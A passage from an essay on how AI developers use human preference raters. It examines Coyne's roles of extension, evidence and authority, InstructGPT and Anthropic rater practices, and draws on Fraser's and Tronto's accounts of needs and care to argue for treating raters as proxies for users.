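Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because reflecting what the designers believe is a different goal from finding out what is true. Coyne makes an exception for designers who themselves want to find out the truth or the community's view. Such designers should choose raters who are good at finding it out, whether or not those raters think like them.

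Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who points out that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because jurors are chosen at random. Even so, a rater may feel torn between reporting the truth and representing other people.

Confusion about these roles can cause three kinds of failure, two of which are self-defeat and fragmentation. In what Coyne calls self-defeat, parts of a project work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit people to report their community's standards and then drop those who disagree with its researchers. Fragmentation occurs when the instructions are unclear about whose standard to use. Some raters then predict company policy, others report facts and others follow their own taste, and nobody can tell from the labels which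 of these a rater did.

Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match what they do. Coyne considers this especially serious because it affects who gets the blame for harm. A company could say that experts or the public made a decision that its own staff controlled, which Coyne suggests calling "responsibility laundering."

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

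Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension, citing its hiring tests, which compared applicants with researchers, and a statement by Ouyang and colleagues that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The hiring tests support this classification well, but the statement is weaker evidence because it is one of four caveats about whose preferences had shaped the model. The others concern the raters, the customers who sent the prompts, and a customer waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues add that they do not claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

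The researchers were therefore acknowledging their influence on the model, which doesn't mean they wanted it to share their preferences. Their stated aim was a model that acts on users' intentions, and they warned that raters who had read only the prompt might misjudge those intentions.

The project fits Coyne's exception better, since its designers wanted to find out what users meant. By Coyne's reasoning, OpenAI should then have chosen raters for their ability to understand users. Instead, it tested them against its researchers, which makes sense only if the researchers understood users well. Coyne identifies self-defeat in OpenAI's decision to also ask applicants which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge, but testing them against researchers looks like a more serious case.

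Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" as an example of fragmentation. Raters had more guidance than this, because a page of definitions followed. But Coyne's criticism holds up because the definitions used different standards. Raters were to judge helpfulness by the user's intention, truthfulness by the facts, and borderline cases by which answer they would rather receive themselves.

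Coyne classifies the raters' role in Anthropic's early project as evidence. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim "to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and they didn't dismiss raters for disagreeing with them, so the raters were not simply extending the researchers' own judgment. It's less clear what the raters were giving evidence about. They had written the requests themselves, and their instructions told them to ask whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". Someone who judges a reply to their own request is speaking for themselves rather than reporting a fact about the world or their community's views, and none of Coyne's roles quite describes this.

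Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers departed from treating raters as sources of evidence when they discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which made the raters' judgements less independent.

Coyne's main example of authority is jury learning, the system that lets a developer specify whose predicted judgements count. It gives more weight to groups whose views a simple average would obscure. But the developer chooses the jury and a model predicts its votes, so the people it represents never decide anything. A developer who disliked a verdict could also change the jury, so the jury can't bind the developer as a legislature can.

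### Separate roles for separate questions

Coyne recommends splitting rating work into separate questions and choosing a suitable role for raters in each. Designers can decide whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, because there is no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Knowledgeable raters should check a medication dose. To find out whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable, a developer needs evidence of what the community thinks.

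Coyne illustrates authority with the question of whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The election had a winner, but Coyne thinks the way an assistant handles such a question affects democratic life, so the public should have a say in it.

This approach costs more because each question needs its own raters and training data. The developer must also still decide how much weight to give each answer. Coyne replies that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, and that the developer can ask who should set it: the designers, people with relevant evidence or a representative group. That is fair, but someone must still choose who sets the weights. At present the developer makes that choice, as in *Safe RLHF*.

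For the headache question, doctors could say which symptoms are dangerous, and the developer could choose the tone. Evidence about users could show how many people who ask it work at a desk. The developer would still not know what the particular person asking needs.

### The rater as the user's proxy

Coyne's scheme includes the designers, the facts and the public, but it includes the user only as a member of the public. A rater who guesses what one person needs is arguably acting as that person's proxy, though Coyne does not make this argument.

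When someone is late for dinner and a friend orders for them, the friend should choose what the latecomer would want or, if the friend knows about an allergy, what is safe for them to eat. The friend shouldn't choose what the restaurant most wants to sell, or a popular dish that the latecomer is allergic to. Being a typical member of the public doesn't help the friend choose well.

If raters are proxies, developers should choose them for how accurately they guess what users need. Developers should instruct raters to say what the user seems to need and what they would have to know to be sure. They should also check the labels against users' judgements and, where possible, against what happened afterwards. If raters disagree because they pictured different users, developers should treat that as a reason for the assistant to ask the user a question.

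Raters do part of a proxy's job, but they lack the standing a proxy normally has. A patient who appoints a medical proxy usually picks someone they trust, who knows them and may have to explain the decisions later. The person with the headaches didn't choose Ana or Ben, and neither rater knows that person or will ever have to explain a choice to them.

Coyne could reply that what a user needs is a fact, so the evidence role already covers it. This works for a simple intention, such as which "Mercury" someone meant, but users also have a say in what counts as helping them. If a pharmacist gives evidence that a dose is dangerous, the patient's disagreement doesn't make it safe. But if a rater thinks someone wants a cheerful wedding speech and the person says they want a solemn one, the person's word settles the matter. A proxy therefore gives evidence about what a user needs, and the user keeps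 the authority to overrule it. This resembles the mixture of evidence and authority that Coyne finds most plausible, except that the authority belongs to the user.

A more serious objection is that the label doesn't help the person who wrote the prompt. That conversation has usually ended, and the developer uses the label to train an assistant that will answer other people. In this respect a rater is more like someone who helps to write a general rule. Calling the rater a proxy therefore describes the task better than the label's effect, because a rater can represent one user faithfully and still teach the assistant something that is wrong for other users.

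Raters should not always represent what the user wants, because other people have interests too. A user might ask how to poison a neighbour, for example. Ouyang and colleagues note that even helpfulness can involve more than one party. A business that builds on OpenAI's model may want to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, while those people may want a quick answer, so a rater has to know which of them to represent.

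The argument is strongest for ordinary requests, where little is at stake for anyone but the user. Here it conflicts with part of Coyne's view, which is that companies' property rights and reputations favour extension for matters of style and helpfulness. Ownership is a good reason to let a company choose a formal tone, much as a shop chooses its decor, but it doesn't make the company an authority on whether the advice solved the user's problem.

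### Who interprets a need

Philosophers and political scientists argued about who may define other people's needs long before AI assistants existed. Nancy Fraser took up the question in "Talking about Needs" (1989), and a later version of the essay appears in her *Fortunes of Feminism*. She was writing about welfare politics, so applying her ideas to raters goes beyond what she argued.

Fraser observes that claims about needs have the form "A needs X in order to Y". Nearly everyone would agree that homeless people need shelter in order to live, but people disagree about whether this means a bed in a temporary shelter or a permanent home, and then about whether people need rent subsidies, jobs or childcare to keep a home. Disagreement tends to grow as the claims become more specific. Whoever gets to specify what people need has political power, even if everyone agrees on the general need.

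The person with the headaches plainly needs them to stop. For that, they might need more water, a diagnosis or an employer who ventilates the workshop. Both answers that Ana and Ben saw leave the problem to the individual, so neither rater could choose one that mentioned the employer's duties. The comparison had narrowed the possible interpretations of the need before any rater saw the prompt. Fraser warns against assuming that the available ways of discussing needs are adequate and fair, and choosing between two machine-written answers is an unusually narrow way to discuss them.

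In the conclusion to *The Struggle over Needs* (1989), Fraser argues that some interpretations of needs are better than others. She would judge an interpretation by how inclusive and equal the discussion behind it was, and by whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage. She doesn't think we can judge it by comparing it with the need "as it really is in itself", or by finding a group with a privileged view.

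Preference labelling does badly on the first test because users can't take part and raters who dispute the guidelines may lose work. It can also fail the second test, as in the college-advice chatbot example.

Fraser's tests suit some needs better than others. *On Nancy Fraser's “Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation”*, a critique of one of her related essays, objects that she leaves needs without a foundation. The objection has some force in medicine, since a person breathing carbon monoxide needs fresh air even if the discussion was unfair. Fraser's refusal to privilege any group also works better for housing policy than for a single conversation, because a user knows things about their own life that nobody else in the process does.

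Fraser favours turning justified claims about needs into rights, partly to guard against paternalism. For users of AI assistants, this might mean a right to refuse human review, see what the system has inferred about their needs, and correct those inferences. They would then depend less on how well a stranger understood them.

### Whether the help met the need

Political scientist Joan Tronto asks how an institution can tell whether it is caring for people well. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010), she describes four phases of care, which she developed with Berenice Fisher. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and someone evaluates how well the care met it, a phase Tronto calls care-receiving. In an earlier book, which Bennett (2023) quotes in *Degrees of Care*, she wrote that the receiver's response is "the only way to know that caring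 needs have actually been met". For example, a carer may be right that someone is hungry but bring food they can't chew.

Tronto's phases of care help to show what is missing from preference labelling, although she wasn't writing about AI and an assistant that edits a spreadsheet isn't providing care in any ordinary sense. The developer decides which needs to serve and takes responsibility for them by building the assistant, and the assistant produces an answer. A rater then evaluates the answer in place of the person who received it. Tronto's seven warning signs of poor institutional care include treating people's needs as already known and excluding receivers from judging their care because they lack expertise.

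However, Tronto would not simply replace raters with thumbs-up buttons. She criticises hospitals and other institutions for measuring customer satisfaction, because satisfying people may not be the same as caring for them adequately. She also objects to nursing surveys that only the patient may fill in, since relatives may judge the care at least as well as the patient can.

Bennett points out that Tronto later made this explicit, writing that when receivers can't respond, other people in the setting may be able to assess the care. Other theorists, such as Nel Noddings, hold that an act counts as caring only if the receiver recognises it as caring. Bennett rejects this requirement and argues that care comes in degrees. On that view, a warning that a program has a second fault can help a user even if it annoys them.

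Tronto's allowance for other judges doesn't obviously extend to raters. A daughter visiting a nursing home can see whether her mother is eating and ask why she has stopped, but a rater can't observe users or ask them questions.

Tronto concludes that a caring institution needs a place where people can argue about needs. She suggests, for example, giving home-care workers paid time to meet, compare notes and influence the rules they work under. The chat rooms where OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters discussed difficult cases did some of this. But the users whose needs they discussed weren't there, and researchers had the final say.

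### The case for deciding on users' behalf

Someone has to decide what a good answer is before an assistant has users, because otherwise the text the model learned from would determine it. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that no single system can suit everyone or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. These are good reasons to use raters to set a starting point, but weaker reasons to keep it when users' responses show that it fails them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers could let different groups adapt a model to their own preferences, though somebody would still have to decide which groups to include.

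Developers are also accountable in ways that raters are not. A court can order a company to pay for the harm its product causes, but nobody could sensibly hold a contractor responsible for one label among hundreds of thousands. Coyne sees this as an advantage of extension, because the designers keep full responsibility, whereas the evidence and authority roles give them some grounds for saying that the decision wasn't theirs. But Coyne also warns that extension risks paternalism, since it leaves decisions to a few unelected people. A company can also be answerable for a mistake without knowing what the user needed. And users can hold it to account only if they know how it made its choices, which is hard to find out when most rating guidelines are secret.

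A rater's mistake may matter less if the user can correct the assistant in conversation. If the assistant suggests a baked dish, a user without an oven can tell it so and get another recipe. For many everyday requests, such correction is probably a better safeguard than any improvement in rating. It fails when the user can't see what is wrong. A student who has never heard of a grant won't complain that the assistant left it out, and someone who is told a plausible but dangerous dose may take it.

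Finally, trained outsiders sometimes judge better than the person who asked. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update that users liked. Tronto accepts that identifying some needs takes professional expertise, but adds that professionals may have their own agendas. Jesenková (2025) argues in *The Relationship of Care and Power* that inequality between the people who give and receive care is not necessarily connected with the abuse of power, and emphasises responsiveness.

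Expertise justifies some decisions better than others. A doctor knows that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches, and the person asking may not. But medical training doesn't qualify the doctor to decide whether that person should lose a day's pay to have mild headaches investigated. Raters can judge whether an answer explains the risk clearly and leaves that decision to the person, without guessing what the person would decide.
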